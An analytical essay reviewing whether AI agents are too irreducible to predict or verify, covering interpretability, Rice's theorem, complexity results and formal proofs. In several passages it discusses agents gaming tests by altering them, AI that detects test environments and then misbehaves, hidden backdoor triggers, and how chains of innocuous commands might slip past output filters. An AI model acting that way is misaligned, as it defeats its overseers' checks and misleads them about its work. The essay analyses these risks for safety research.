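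Only one of the three ecological reasons, the dense network of effects, is about the lack of a shortcut for predicting the system. The other two are about things the forecaster doesn't know, which is not what Wolfram means by irreducibility. The ecologists also use a stricter idea of irreducibility, in which the only way to learn a system's future is to let it unfold at its own pace. That makes sense for a forest, because nobody can copy one and run the copy faster, but engineers can copy an agent.

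A later paper, *More complex complexity* (Beckage, Kauffman and colleagues, 2012), makes the comparison with biology look even weaker. It argues that some systems are more irreducible than others. Physical systems and simple automata follow fixed rules, so a coarse description of them loses the least information. Biological systems are more irreducible because their rules evolve, and human societies are more so because people imagine new possibilities and act on them. The paper argues for this ranking but does not measure it. If it is right, an agent whose weights stay fixed during a run belongs with the automata, though its environment may belong with the societies. Park's claim is therefore more plausible for an agent that negotiates with customers than for one that repairs code in a closed folder.

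Park illustrates irreducibility with a picture from the 2011 paper of a three-color automaton, Wolfram's code 1599, whose whole pattern changes when one starting cell changes. In the same paper, the ecologists also ran this automaton from 100,000 random starts, added up the colors in the row after 100 steps, and plotted how often each total occurred. As with gliders in the Game of Life, sampling shows how often each outcome occurs, even though predicting any one run exactly seems to require simulating it.

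### Knowing that AlphaZero will win

Park's premise concerns detailed forecasts, but Park concludes by dismissing the study of internals altogether. Erik Jenner, an AI safety researcher, pointed out this gap in a comment on the essay. Jenner finds it obvious that nobody will predict an advanced AI's exact actions without running it, but researchers might still find easily obtained facts about its internals that answer a coarse question, such as whether it will kill everyone.

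Jenner's example is AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind that learned chess by playing against itself. Nobody can predict its moves without running it, but anyone who knows roughly how it works can predict that it will win. Suppose a chess program consisted of one large network. If researchers found that it searched through possible continuations and gave high scores to positions in which it was clearly winning, they could guess before its first game that it was a good player.

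The forecast that AlphaZero will win works because many sequences of moves end in a win, and the search keeps steering toward one of them. The forecast requires knowing both that the program is skilled and what it is trying to achieve. AlphaZero's goal is easy to know because its designers trained it to win. A coding agent's goal is hard to know. An agent that is very good at making tests pass could repair the code or alter the tests, and we can't tell which it will do from its skill alone.

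Jenner also imagined researchers finding a computation that seemed to check whether an AI was still in a test environment. In this scenario, when they changed the result of the check, the AI began trying to scam simulated people. Jenner called the scenario unrealistically optimistic, but saw nothing in Park's argument that ruled it out.

Park agreed that a very lucky researcher could extract such facts, but expected progress to be slow. Park also suspected that an intention to deceive, though easy to describe from outside, is spread through a network in fine detail, and compared this to the way genes produce the sex drive. Evolution selected animals for leaving descendants but gave them a drive for sex, which contraception now lets people satisfy without having children. Scientists learned this almost entirely by watching behavior, and they still understand little about which genes combine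 to produce the drive.

Another commenter, Beth, objected that the argument would also imply that we can't make useful predictions about people, though we do, from their goals, habits and knowledge. Park agreed, and replied that the main point was how hard it is to identify someone's intentions from their brain alone.

These replies replace the essay's claim that internals offer no shortcut with a forecast that researchers probably won't find one in time by looking inside. Irreducibility gives little support to that forecast. Even if there is no faster way to derive an agent's tokens, finding a variable that predicts whether the agent cheats could take a short or a long time. The comparison with genes is better evidence, but it depends on networks being about as hard to study as genomes.

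Another commenter objected that the concept of irreducibility turns a matter of degree, how hard a system is to predict, into a yes or no. Every science except fundamental physics relies on coarse models, which are fairly dependable in chemistry and much less so in ecology. Coarse models of networks might be only as dependable as those in ecology, because networks are so complicated, or as dependable as those in chemistry, because experiments on networks are so repeatable.

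Zwirn's strict definition classifies processes as irreducible or not, but it applies only to those that continue without limit, and a coding agent stops after at most a few hundred tool calls. For a run of that length, a forecaster needs to know how accurate a prediction can be with a given amount of computation, which a yes-or-no classification doesn't provide.

### The Human Brain Project

Park cites the Human Brain Project, which the European Union launched in 2013. Its founder, the neuroscientist Henry Markram, said it would reconstruct and simulate the human brain at the level of cells within a decade. It ended in 2023 without doing so. Park argues that irreducibility imposed a hard limit on the project, and warns that Anthropic could waste money in the same way by trying to interpret large models circuit by circuit.

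The scientists quoted in Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer* (2023) give other reasons, mainly unpopular leadership and scattered, unfocused research. In 2014 the managers cut much of the work on cognition, and 18 laboratories left. None of the scientists mentions irreducibility, although many had thought the goal far-fetched from the start.

Park's phrase "crash and burn" is also too strong. The Human Brain Project received €607 million, produced detailed maps of about 200 brain regions, and built models of individual patients' brains that doctors are testing in epilepsy surgery. Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues (2024) reviewed the project for the European Commission in *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* and called its results impressive. But they judged it largely by the research platform it built, so their praise doesn't show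 that the original goal was feasible.

People who simulate brains mostly complain about missing data. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* describes their models as "severely data-constrained". According to the 2026 review *Connectomes*, even a complete wiring diagram doesn't show whether a connection excites or inhibits the next neuron, or how strong the connection is, so researchers have to estimate both.

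Beren Millidge, who has worked in neuroscience, replied to Park with a list of ways in which networks are easier to study than brains. Researchers can easily read and change a network's internal values, and they know exactly how its parts connect, how it was trained and on what data. They can also experiment on identical copies, while a neuroscientist has to use different animals that have led different lives. A typical experiment on mice takes months of training and yields noisy data from a tiny fraction of the brain. An experiment on a network can consist of loading the model, changing something and looking at the outputs.

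Park anticipated this reply and answered that easier access would speed up research only moderately, because the agents would still be irreducible. A deeper problem with the comparison is that the Human Brain Project was trying to build a running model that behaved like the brain, whereas anyone who has an agent's weights and scaffold already has an exact running model of the agent. They still need to understand it, and a failure to build a simulation is weak evidence about how hard it is to understand one that works.

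Brain simulation has also advanced since 2022, when Park described progress toward a causally accurate brain model as marginal at best. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) simulated more than 127,000 neurons of a fruit fly's brain, using connections from a wiring diagram and a drastically simplified model of each neuron. The model predicted that 11 of 106 types of neuron would each make a fly extend its mouthpart to feed when activated. When the researchers activated the neurons in living flies, 10 of those 11 types triggered the movement, as did 4 of the 95 types that the model predicted would have no effect.

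The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types. Someone who always answered "no effect" would have been right about 92, so the model's 10 correct answers out of 11 positive predictions are much better evidence. The wiring mattered, because signals from sugar-sensing neurons reached the feeding muscle's neuron in every simulation with the real connection strengths, but in only 1 of 100 with shuffled ones. Although this was one simple movement in a small animal, a simplified model predicted the behavior of a brain once the data were available.

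*The digital sphinx* (Tuthill and colleagues, 2026) shows how such models can mislead. The researchers connected a worm's wiring diagram to a simulated fly's body and trained another network to translate between the two. The simulated fly walked like a real one, so a model can reproduce an animal's behavior without containing its mechanism. The same caution applies to explanations of AI agents. A copy of an agent's weights contains the right mechanism, but an explanation that only reproduces the agent's outputs may not, and it could fail when the inputs change.

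### Terabytes into a paragraph

A related argument is that an advanced AI model's behavior can't be captured in an explanation short enough for a person to keep in mind. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott describe AI models as complex systems, with huge numbers of parts and countless weak connections. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by tracing molecules, and they think researchers who trace circuits are making a similar mistake. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while a person can keep only about a paragraph in mind. If a paragraph could capture the model's behavior, the model could presumably be far smaller.

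They add that a short explanation drops the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. They quote a 2018 interview in which the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that if simple rules were enough to detect a pedestrian in an image, someone would have solved the problem long ago.

This is a good argument against explaining everything a model does in one paragraph. However, a terabyte is a billion times as long as a paragraph, and an explanation could be any length in between. An explanation of one gigabyte would be about as long as a thousand thick books. Nobody could keep it in mind, but a program could search it for the parts relevant to a question. Mathematicians have accepted something similar since 1976, when a computer checked well over a thousand cases in the proof that four colors are enough for any map. People could test a long explanation without reading it all by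 comparing its predictions with what the agent does on new inputs. These tests could still miss rare inputs on which the explanation fails.

An explanation also only needs to cover what someone wants to predict. Much of what a large model stores is factual knowledge, such as the names of rivers, which probably has no bearing on whether a coding agent alters tests. Millidge made a similar point to Park. If a network has separate parts for planning and for modeling the world, researchers could learn a lot from the planning part without knowing how the network represents chairs. But if facts and plans overlap throughout the weights, a partial explanation may be almost as hard to obtain as a full one.

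Worden (2026) claims in *AI and World Models* that the only possible theory of a large network is the list of its billions of weights, so using the theory means running the network. Worden compares the network to a program that multiplies by looking up answers in an enormous table of unknown origin. However many answers we check, the next might be wrong. But if we can read the table, a program could compare every entry with the correct product. If they all matched, "this table gives the products" would be a complete theory in five words, which counts against Worden's conclusion. Nobody knows whether an agent's weights have a comparably short description.

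Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that the field's returns have been "roughly nonexistent" after more than a decade of work. In 2021 researchers found that a neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one clear kind of sentence, but the pattern disappeared with a different set of texts. In 2023 Google DeepMind spent months explaining how its model Chinchilla did one task, but the explanation held up less well when the format of the task changed slightly. This record supports Park's expectation that progress will be slow, at least with the methods available up to May 2025. It gives little support to the claim that internals offer no shortcut. Hendrycks and Hiscott themselves prefer to study patterns of activity across many neurons, which also requires looking inside the network.

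### Are the valuable abilities the unexplainable ones?

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, tries to prove by contradiction that large language models (LLMs) can't be fully explained. A full explanation would be a set of human-readable rules that described a model's behavior on every input. Such a set would be equivalent to an expert system, a type of program popular in the 1980s that applied if-then rules drawn from interviews with specialists. But expert systems are much weaker than language models, so the rules can't describe everything the model does. Cheng concludes that a model's valuable abilities are exactly those that no such rules can capture.

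The argument uses "expert system" in two senses. Its historical evidence is about the rules that people managed to write in the 1980s, which were too weak. The proof requires every possible set of rules to be too weak, including sets a million times longer that nobody could have obtained from an interview, and no historical record could show that. If "rules" means any exact instructions, a network run by a computer is a counterexample, since its weights and arithmetic form a finite list of steps that reproduces all its abilities. If "rules" means something short enough for a person to follow, the argument shows at most that no short list is complete, which is close to what Hendrycks and Hiscott say.

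Even a sound proof that rules can't capture everything a model does would not support the conclusion, because the part left over could include useless quirks as well as valuable skills. The part that rules do capture could also be valuable. Multiplication, for example, is useful and follows rules that children learn.

Cheng also rejects explanations that machines produce. Cheng argues that we would then need to explain the machine that did the explaining, and so on forever. But we can test an explanation's predictions without knowing how it was produced. Cheng also argues that, by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a complex system can't fully describe itself. But the theorem limits what a formal system can prove. It doesn't prevent a program from containing a complete description of itself, and programmers have long written programs that print their own code.

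Cheng does see value in partial explanations that reduce the most dangerous blind spots. This view is close to Jenner's, and nothing in the proof counts against it.

### The ant and the beach

In *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969), Herbert Simon described an ant walking home across a beach. Its path twists around pebbles and ripples in the sand and would look complicated if drawn. Simon argued that the complexity comes mostly from the beach. The ant may be following a simple procedure, such as heading roughly for home and turning aside at obstacles.

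Someone who understood this ant perfectly would still need a map of the beach to draw its path, however much computing power they had. They lack information, and Park's argument conflates this with the lack of a shortcut. Either obstacle can arise in predicting a coding agent. Suppose the agent's only job is to copy the first line of a file into a report. Its behavior is trivial to explain, but nobody can predict what the report will contain without seeing the file. Now suppose its job is to find the color of the millionth cell in rule 30's center column. The forecaster knows everything relevant, but nobody knows a way to get the answer without a very long computation. Bedau's definition of weak emergence separates the two obstacles because his micro facts include everything that enters the system from outside.

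In the last long reply in the discussion, Park accepts that researchers could in principle know everything about a network's internals and training, but says they would still lack complete knowledge of the environment in which the agent will work. For example, they can't test how an AI would behave in a world where someone had broken RSA, a widely used encryption method, if they can't create such a world. Another commenter similarly says that some dangers may arise only from long feedback between an AI and the world, so studying the internals alone would not reveal them.

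Both are right that the weights don't contain the environment's future inputs, such as tomorrow's error messages, though the weights do preserve traces of the training text. But missing inputs would limit predictions about Simon's simple ant just as much, so they are no evidence that agents are irreducible. They also limit every method of prediction, including running a copy of the agent, because the copy needs the same inputs.

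Even without knowing the beach, one can predict what the ant will do if it meets a pebble. An agent's policy $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is a complete set of such conditional predictions, and running the network on a single state gives one of them. Mechanistic understanding could add a summary that covers many states at once, for example that the agent edits a test whenever several honest repairs have failed and the test file isn't locked. A company could then prevent these edits by locking the test files or limiting the number of attempts, without knowing which projects its customers will bring.

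Conditional predictions are much less useful for predicting an agent's trajectory, because its actions change the inputs it gets next. If the environment could respond to each action in only three ways, twenty steps would allow about 3.5 billion histories. A forecaster would need to know which one will happen, and can't learn that from the agent's internals.

But some conclusions hold in every history. If the scaffold refuses any command that writes to the test folder, the agent won't edit those files that way, whatever it reads and however irreducible it is. Park favors this sort of plan, and one of the essay's examples is limiting an AI's possible actions. The guarantee extends only to what the rule covers, so an agent that can't edit a test might still change the settings that determine which tests run.

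### When running a copy counts as a prediction

Park's advice to run the agent can be a good way to predict what software will do. Suppose a programmer copies the project folder, disconnects the copy from the internet and starts the coding agent on it. If the seed, the order of the arithmetic and the tools' responses are the same as in the real run, this rehearsal shows exactly what the real run will do. Twenty rehearsals with different seeds give a rough answer to the rate question. If a rehearsal produces an honest repair, the programmer can simply keep the repaired copy and may not need the real run.

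The method stops working when nobody can copy the environment. An agent that negotiates with a supplier gets answers that depend on the supplier's mood, the market and perhaps another company's agent. A simulated supplier can show how the agent responds to plausible answers, but not which answers the agent will get. Rehearsals also can't settle the universal question.

Running the agent can itself be dangerous. Park compared the right precautions to those of laboratories that handle deadly viruses, and proposed testing powerful AI in sealed environments. Millidge agreed that such environments are necessary, but argued that researchers should learn as much as possible beforehand, because they can examine the weights before the AI has run. Jenner asked how anyone could find out by experiment that an AI was deceptive without giving it a real chance to betray them. To avoid that, the experimenters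 would have to fool the AI into believing that a fake chance was real.

A network can distinguish a test from real use only through its inputs. If a copy receives the same tokens as the original, the same arithmetic gives the same probabilities for its next action. An agent can therefore behave well in tests and badly in use only if something in the test differs, such as a folder with an artificial name or a customer who answers too quickly. Researchers could avoid such differences by recording an agent's inputs in real use and replaying them to a copy. But if the copy takes an action that the original didn't, the recording contains no response to it, and the researchers have to invent one. Also, before an agent's first real use, there are no recordings to replay.

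## What undecidability and complexity theorems say about AI agents

No number of trials on copies of a project can show whether any input would make a coding agent alter the project's tests. A better check would be a program that reads the agent's code and weights and reports whether such an input exists. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no checker of this kind can work for every program. Several recent papers conclude from Rice's theorem and related results that people can never fully predict, verify or control advanced AI agents.

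### Rice's theorem

By Rice's theorem, every non-trivial property of a program's behavior is undecidable, meaning that no single algorithm can tell correctly, for every program, whether the program has it. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. One example is whether a program ever outputs a command that overwrites a test file. The theorem doesn't apply to properties of a program's text, such as whether it has more than 100 lines, which can be checked by counting.

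The proof relies on Turing's result that no algorithm can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will stop. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program would ever output the overwriting command. Take any program M and any input w, and write a new program Q that silently runs M on w and, if M stops, outputs the command. Q outputs the command exactly when M stops on w, so we could use the checker on Q to find out whether M stops on w. This would work for every M and w, which contradicts Turing's result, so the checker can't exist. The same argument works for other behaviors if Q performs them instead of outputting the command, with a small change for properties that a program has when it runs forever without output.

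The theorem is about all programs together and doesn't limit what we can learn about any one of them. For a single program, the answer is either yes or no, so one of two trivial algorithms, "print yes" and "print no", is correct. A proof about that program can tell us which one.

The theorem also assumes unbounded memory. A computer with $m$ bits of memory has at most $2^m$ possible states. If it receives no further input and is still running after $2^m$ steps, it must have repeated a state, so it will loop forever. Whether it stops is therefore decidable by simulating it for $2^m$ steps. With a million bits of memory, this method is useless in practice because $2^m$ has more than 300,000 digits.

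Finally, the theorem has little bearing on a single run with a step limit, because anyone who has the micro facts can simulate that run in advance on a copy of the system.

### Undecidable by definition

Azadi (2025), in *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency*, calls an agent autonomous if it and its environment can together simulate a universal Turing machine. The agent supplies the rules for what to write and where to move next, and the environment supplies a potentially infinite tape. We can set up an autonomous agent to imitate any Turing machine step by step, and make the agent's goal the state in which that machine stops. No algorithm can tell, for every such agent, whether it will reach its goal.

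Azadi's central theorem, that genuine autonomy implies undecidability, follows almost directly from its definition of autonomy. The theorem is therefore not evidence that an agent needs universal computation to be autonomous in the ordinary sense, such as repairing code without supervision.

A coding agent nevertheless comes close to meeting the definition. Its context window is bounded, but a Turing machine needs only a short list of rules, which could fit in the prompt, and a tape, which could be a file. More simply, the agent could write and run a program that simulates a Turing machine. A real agent doesn't meet the definition because its disk is finite and its scaffold limits both the number of tool calls and the time each command may take. The scaffold needs the time limit as well as the call limit because an agent with only two calls left can use them to write and start a program that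 never stops.

Azadi also argues that undecidability implies computational irreducibility. To prove this, Azadi assumes a shortcut to the agent's later states and uses it to check those states one by one until the goal appears. This procedure would find the goal if the agent reaches it, but would search forever if the agent doesn't. Ordinary simulation has the same limitation, so the existence of a shortcut would not contradict undecidability.

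A system can have undecidable long-run behavior without being computationally irreducible. Suppose a universal computer waits for $2^k$ ticks of a clock before its $k$th step. Whether it will ever stop is still undecidable. But it takes fewer than 30 steps in the first billion ticks, so we can find its state at the billionth tick by simulating those steps and skipping the waiting.

The paper's formal definition of irreducibility also has a problem, because no process whose running time keeps growing with its input can meet it. The definition requires the shortest program that turns the input into the output to be about as long as the process's running time, but the process's own program turns the input into the output and has a fixed length.

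### Is misalignment unavoidable?

An AI system is misaligned when it does not act as people intend. Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2025), in *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem*, claim to prove that some misalignment is inevitable. In their proof, an agent simulates a Turing machine internally, gives a constant output once the machine stops, and keeps changing its output as long as the machine runs. Determining whether the agent's outputs eventually settle would require determining whether the machine stops, which no algorithm can do for every machine. They conclude that AI behavior is "unpredictable, irreducible, and uncontrollable", and that steering it is impossible "for exactly the same reason".

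No algorithm can sort all possible agents into aligned and misaligned, but it doesn't follow that every agent is misaligned. A program that answers every request with "I can't help with that" is useless, but its outputs never change. Engineers also don't need to sort all possible agents to steer one. They only have to build an agent that behaves as they want, and they can avoid designs they can't analyze.

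The experiments in the same work fit poorly with the claim about steering. In the published version, *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026), chatbots held ten debates, producing 1,029 comments, while provocative participants tried to change their opinions. The commercial models kept to a narrower range of opinions than the open ones, which Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues attribute to the companies' built-in restrictions. If they are right, companies can steer their models at least to some extent.

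The published version is also more cautious about which systems the proof covers. It ties the result to AI that approaches general intelligence and to "basic assumptions of universality and incompleteness". Today's coding agents don't meet these assumptions. The proof requires an agent that can run forever with unlimited memory, and it describes one whose internal parameters change as it adapts. A coding agent's weights stay fixed, and it stops after at most a few hundred tool calls, so its outputs can't keep changing forever.

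### Verifying systems that rewrite themselves

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) makes a more careful argument about verification. It concerns artificial general intelligences that can carry out any computation and rewrite themselves without restriction. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can correctly determine, for every such system, whether it is safe.

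The paper then applies Rice's theorem again to self-modification. Suppose a rule $\Phi$ turns each program into its next version, and we want to know in advance whether a safe program's next version will also be safe. If $\Phi$ depends only on what a program does, then "has the same safety status after the change" is a property of behavior. This property is non-trivial if $\Phi$ makes at least one safe program unsafe and meets one further technical condition. In that case, Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can predict it for every program.

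A coding agent doesn't rewrite its network during a run, though its notes and files change. Its developer may replace the network every few months, but each new version is a fixed program that the developer can examine before release. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that checking any one fixed, finite system is decidable, and that one could stop a changing system after each step and check it again, though this causes delay. Gumbau Mezquita also grants that whether a particular system ever goes wrong is an empirical question that no general theorem can settle in advance.

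Another of its theorems is that every honest verifier with limited resources can be fooled. The proof assumes that the verifier examines the system's behavior on a finite set of inputs, and constructs a system that behaves well on those inputs and badly on all others. This argument is sound for testing, but a verifier can also read the program. Anyone who reads a program that ignores its input and prints "hello" knows what it does on infinitely many inputs without testing it. This is a counterexample to the paper's claim that a verifier running for a finite time can inspect only a bounded fragment of a system's behavior.

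The same oversight weakens Gumbau Mezquita's argument that only a system as powerful as a general AI could adequately supervise one, and that the supervisor would then need its own supervisor, and so on without end. But checking a finished mathematical proof is far easier than finding it. A proof checker is a small program, and Martin Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that it will reject any invalid proof, so it doesn't matter if the AI that writes the proofs sometimes produces nonsense. A supervisor can therefore be much simpler than the system it checks, as long as that system can supply proofs.

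### Building agents that always stop

Some computer scientists accept Rice's theorem and propose restricting how agents are built. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) stress that the theorem concerns arbitrary programs, which nobody has to deploy. They argue that engineers could start with a few components that have proven properties, combine them only in ways that preserve those properties, and so build an unlimited number of systems that are safe by construction.

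Melo and colleagues point out that an ordinary neural network always stops, because it performs a fixed number of additions and multiplications. An agent that runs the network in a loop has no such guarantee, since the network might never produce the message that ends the run. Services that run language models face a smaller version of this problem, because a model might never produce the token that ends its reply, so they cut the text off at a maximum length. A step limit in the scaffold does the same for a whole agent, which makes every question about the agent's behavior on a finite set of inputs decidable.

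A decidable property can still be hard to check, and an agent that always stops may do harm first. An earlier version of the work, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), suggests that an agent should be guaranteed to stop within something like $2^{80}$ steps, not $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$. Even at a billion billion steps per second, a single run of $2^{80}$ steps would take about two weeks.

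Melo and colleagues also propose a more practical method, a filter on the network's outputs. A judging function checks whether each output is acceptable given the input, and the filter replaces any output that fails with a harmless one. Every output that leaves the system then passes the check, whatever the network's weights are, and nobody has to understand the network. Melo and colleagues admit that the judging function is hard to write. It is harder to write for agents, because a series of innocent-looking commands might each pass a check that covers one command at a time, yet together disable the tests.

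Gumbau Mezquita replies that undecidability returns in another form even if agents are finite. Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem shows that no algorithm can tell which statements hold in all finite structures, so no general method can certify that a system is safe on every possible finite computer. This is right, but a company that sells an agent needs a guarantee for that agent on the computers that run it. The theorem would matter if the company wanted one certificate to cover every later version, whatever its size.

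Others object that undecidability is irrelevant to real computers because their memory is finite. Melo and colleagues answer that checking a finite computer takes a much larger computer, which would need a still larger one to check it. But a checker for a computer with $m$ bits of memory needs only about twice that much, half for a copy of the computer's state and half for a counter that runs up to $2^m$. The check is impractical because it can take up to $2^m$ steps.

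### Too many inputs to test

Even with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{4{,}699}$ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. This number is finite and the network always stops, so in principle one could answer the universal question for these prompts by running the network on each one. But a machine testing a billion billion prompts per second since the Big Bang would have covered only about $4 \times 10^{35}$. Real agents also read much longer prompts.

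Checking a real agent, then, is possible but takes an enormous amount of computation, unless there is a better method than trying every input. There is one for some networks that use units called ReLUs, as many networks do. A ReLU is on when its input sum is positive, and passes that sum on; otherwise it is off and outputs zero. Once we fix which units are on and which are off, the network reduces to a linear formula, and a computer can quickly find out whether any input that produces this pattern breaks a given rule. The checker can therefore go through patterns instead of inputs, and each pattern may cover infinitely many inputs. But even a network with only 300 ReLUs has up to $2^{300}$ patterns, or about $10^{90}$.

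Complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory problems require, can show how far methods for verifying neural networks might go. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) collects the main results. Verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. This means that a rule-breaking input is easy to confirm once someone has found it, but no known method finds one, or shows there is none, quickly in every case. Bergsträßer and colleagues proved in 2026 that verification is EXPSPACE-complete for a simplified kind of transformer, the type of network used in language models, so the memory needed can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. In these simplified transformers, each attention step picks out a single token, whereas the transformers in commercial models blend information from many.

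Großmann's article also reports Agarwal's result that assumptions about memory affect how hard it is to decide whether a system always meets an alignment requirement. The problem is NP-hard for feedforward networks and undecidable for Turing-complete systems.

### Finding the circuit behind a behavior

There are complexity results both for verifying what a network does and for finding which parts of it are responsible, which is a goal of mechanistic interpretability. *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) tests a common belief among scientists that networks are easy to reverse-engineer because every number in them is visible. Park's critic Millidge used similar reasoning to argue that networks are easier to study than brains.

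A circuit can be defined as a subset of a network's neurons together with the connections between them. It is NP-hard to decide, given a network, an input and a number $u$, whether some circuit of at most $u$ neurons produces the same output on that input as the whole network. A seemingly harder version of the problem, which requires the circuit to match the network on every possible input, is also NP-hard.

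One of their proofs starts from a well-known puzzle. In a group of people, some of whom know each other, are there $k$ people who all know one another? Adolfi and colleagues turn the puzzle into a small network, with one neuron for each person, one for each pair who know each other, and two more. They set the weights so that a matching circuit of

$$\frac{k(k-1)}{2} + k + 2$$

neurons exists exactly when there are $k$ such people. If $k$ is 3, the circuit has 3 neurons for the pairs, 3 for the people and 2 extra, or 8 in all. A fast way of finding the smallest circuit in any network would therefore solve the puzzle quickly, and nobody has found a fast method for that puzzle.

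Searching only for small circuits is still difficult. A network of 1,000 neurons contains about $3 \times 10^{41}$ sets of 20 neurons, and Adolfi and colleagues give strong theoretical reasons to think that no method can avoid this kind of combinatorial explosion in general. They also prove that finding approximate answers is infeasible.

These results concern the smallest circuit, which a researcher may not need. For a single input, we can start with the whole network and remove one neuron at a time, keeping each removal only if the output stays the same, until we can't remove any single neuron without changing it. For 1,000 neurons this takes at most about half a million runs of the network, which is little computation. The remaining circuit may still be much larger than the smallest one. This method doesn't extend to all inputs, because checking that a circuit matches the network on every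 input is another hard verification problem.

### Worst cases and trained networks

All these hardness results describe the worst case. The networks in the proof by Adolfi and colleagues encode puzzles about acquaintances and were not trained on any task. Großmann argues that alignment is not solvable in general, but notes that the verification results don't make every restricted system or property hard to check.

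Other NP-complete problems vary in how hard they are in practice. Chip designers routinely solve examples with millions of variables, because real chips have a regular structure that their programs can exploit. Cryptographers design problems to be too hard to solve quickly. A trained network could resemble either kind of problem, because training rewards its outputs and usually does nothing to make it easy or hard to analyze. None of these theorems establishes how hard it is to verify a typical large network after training, or to find its circuits.

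Großmann cites a 2026 proof in which Ball and colleagues construct language models for which no efficient filter can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. Someone who deliberately hid a trigger in an agent might therefore be able to make it practically undetectable from the prompts alone. The proof doesn't show that ordinary training hides triggers this way, but it is a reason to care where a network came from.

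Like irreducibility, hardness concerns how the computation needed grows with the size of a problem, so these results set no minimum for any single network. Gumbau Mezquita uses chess to show how difficult finite problems can be. An ordinary board allows a finite number of positions, about $10^{44}$, so the best move in each could in principle be worked out, but no computer could go through them all. Checking every position is therefore not a workable way to guarantee that a program never loses, though Jenner could forecast AlphaZero's wins without such a search. A good forecast of a coding agent's behavior may also take little computation, even where a guarantee would take a lot.

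### Proofs about particular programs

Ordinary software gives the most direct evidence that particular cases can be proved even when the general problem is undecidable. Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it can ever crash. Yet engineers have long proved that particular programs can't crash, using formal verification, in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical proof about the code.

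Until recently, formally verifying software took a great deal of work. The usual example is seL4, the small core of an operating system. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), a summary of Kleppmann's post, reports that its 8,700 lines of code needed 200,000 lines of proof and 20 person-years of work. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that the company's model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries in a project with the company Theorem. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). During the project, Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

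According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 small test programs that feed data into the libraries. They show that, in a mathematical model of a particular type of processor and operating system, each program finishes normally on any input smaller than 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. They don't show that the libraries compute the right answers, or that a real processor behaves like the model.

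The number of possible inputs did not prevent a proof. The number of possible files under 64 megabytes has more than 150 million digits, so it is far larger than the $10^{4{,}699}$ prompts. A proof can cover them all because it reasons about the code. Suppose a program copies a message into a space with room for 100 characters and stops after the hundredth. One line of reasoning, with no tests, shows that it can't write outside that space, whatever the message is.

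But programmers write such a limit on purpose, so the reason the program is safe is already in the code, and engineers have to find it to write the proof. If a bug makes the program unsafe, they can fix it and then prove the repaired version safe, as Melo and colleagues would recommend. Nobody wrote a network's weights, so even if an agent never alters a test, the weights may contain no short reason why.

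A proof also needs a precise statement to prove. "This program never writes outside its memory" and "the agent never changes a file in the test folder" are precise, but "the agent never cheats on the tests" isn't. An agent could leave every test file alone and still cheat by writing code that recognizes the test inputs and returns stored answers. A proof that it never changes the test files would be correct, but the software would still be broken. So anyone who wants a guarantee about an agent first has to describe the unwanted behavior in terms that a computer can check, such as particular files, commands or tokens.

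Proof is already feasible for some behaviors, because the scaffold is ordinary code. If a scaffold refuses commands that write to the test folder, one could try to prove that no such command runs. The proof would treat the network as a source of arbitrary text, so the network's size and complexity wouldn't matter, and the guarantee would still hold if the company replaced the network.

Proving that the network itself never proposes such a command on any prompt is much harder, and researchers have so far produced compact proofs about behavior only for small trained networks. For a behavior such as deceiving the user, there isn't yet a precise statement to prove. A list of forbidden tokens can't define deception, because the same sentence can be honest or a lie depending on what the agent has found out. A precise definition might have to refer to variables inside the network, such as one that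 records whether a test has failed, and someone would first have to find them.

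## Whether understanding a network's mechanism is cheaper than running it

Predicting a network's behavior from its mechanism still takes computation. If it takes as much as running the network, understanding the mechanism saves no computation. To learn how often a network gives the right answer, researchers can run it on every possible input, run it on a random sample, or derive the rate from its mechanism. They can then count the arithmetic operations each method needs to reach a given accuracy.

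### Addition on a circle

In modular addition, numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock, so 10 + 5 is 3 modulo 12. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, gave a detailed account of a small transformer that had learned to add modulo 113. ("Grokking" is when a network that has merely memorized its training examples suddenly starts to generalize.)

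The network represents each number as a point on several circles. On the circle with frequency $k$, the number $a$ sits at the angle $wa$, where $w = 2\pi k/113$. From the sines and cosines of the two inputs' angles, the network computes those of $w(a+b)$, which amounts to turning by one angle and then by the other. It then scores every possible answer $c$ using a standard identity:

$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc)$$

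The score reaches its maximum of 1 when $a+b-c$ is a multiple of 113, which makes $c$ the right answer.

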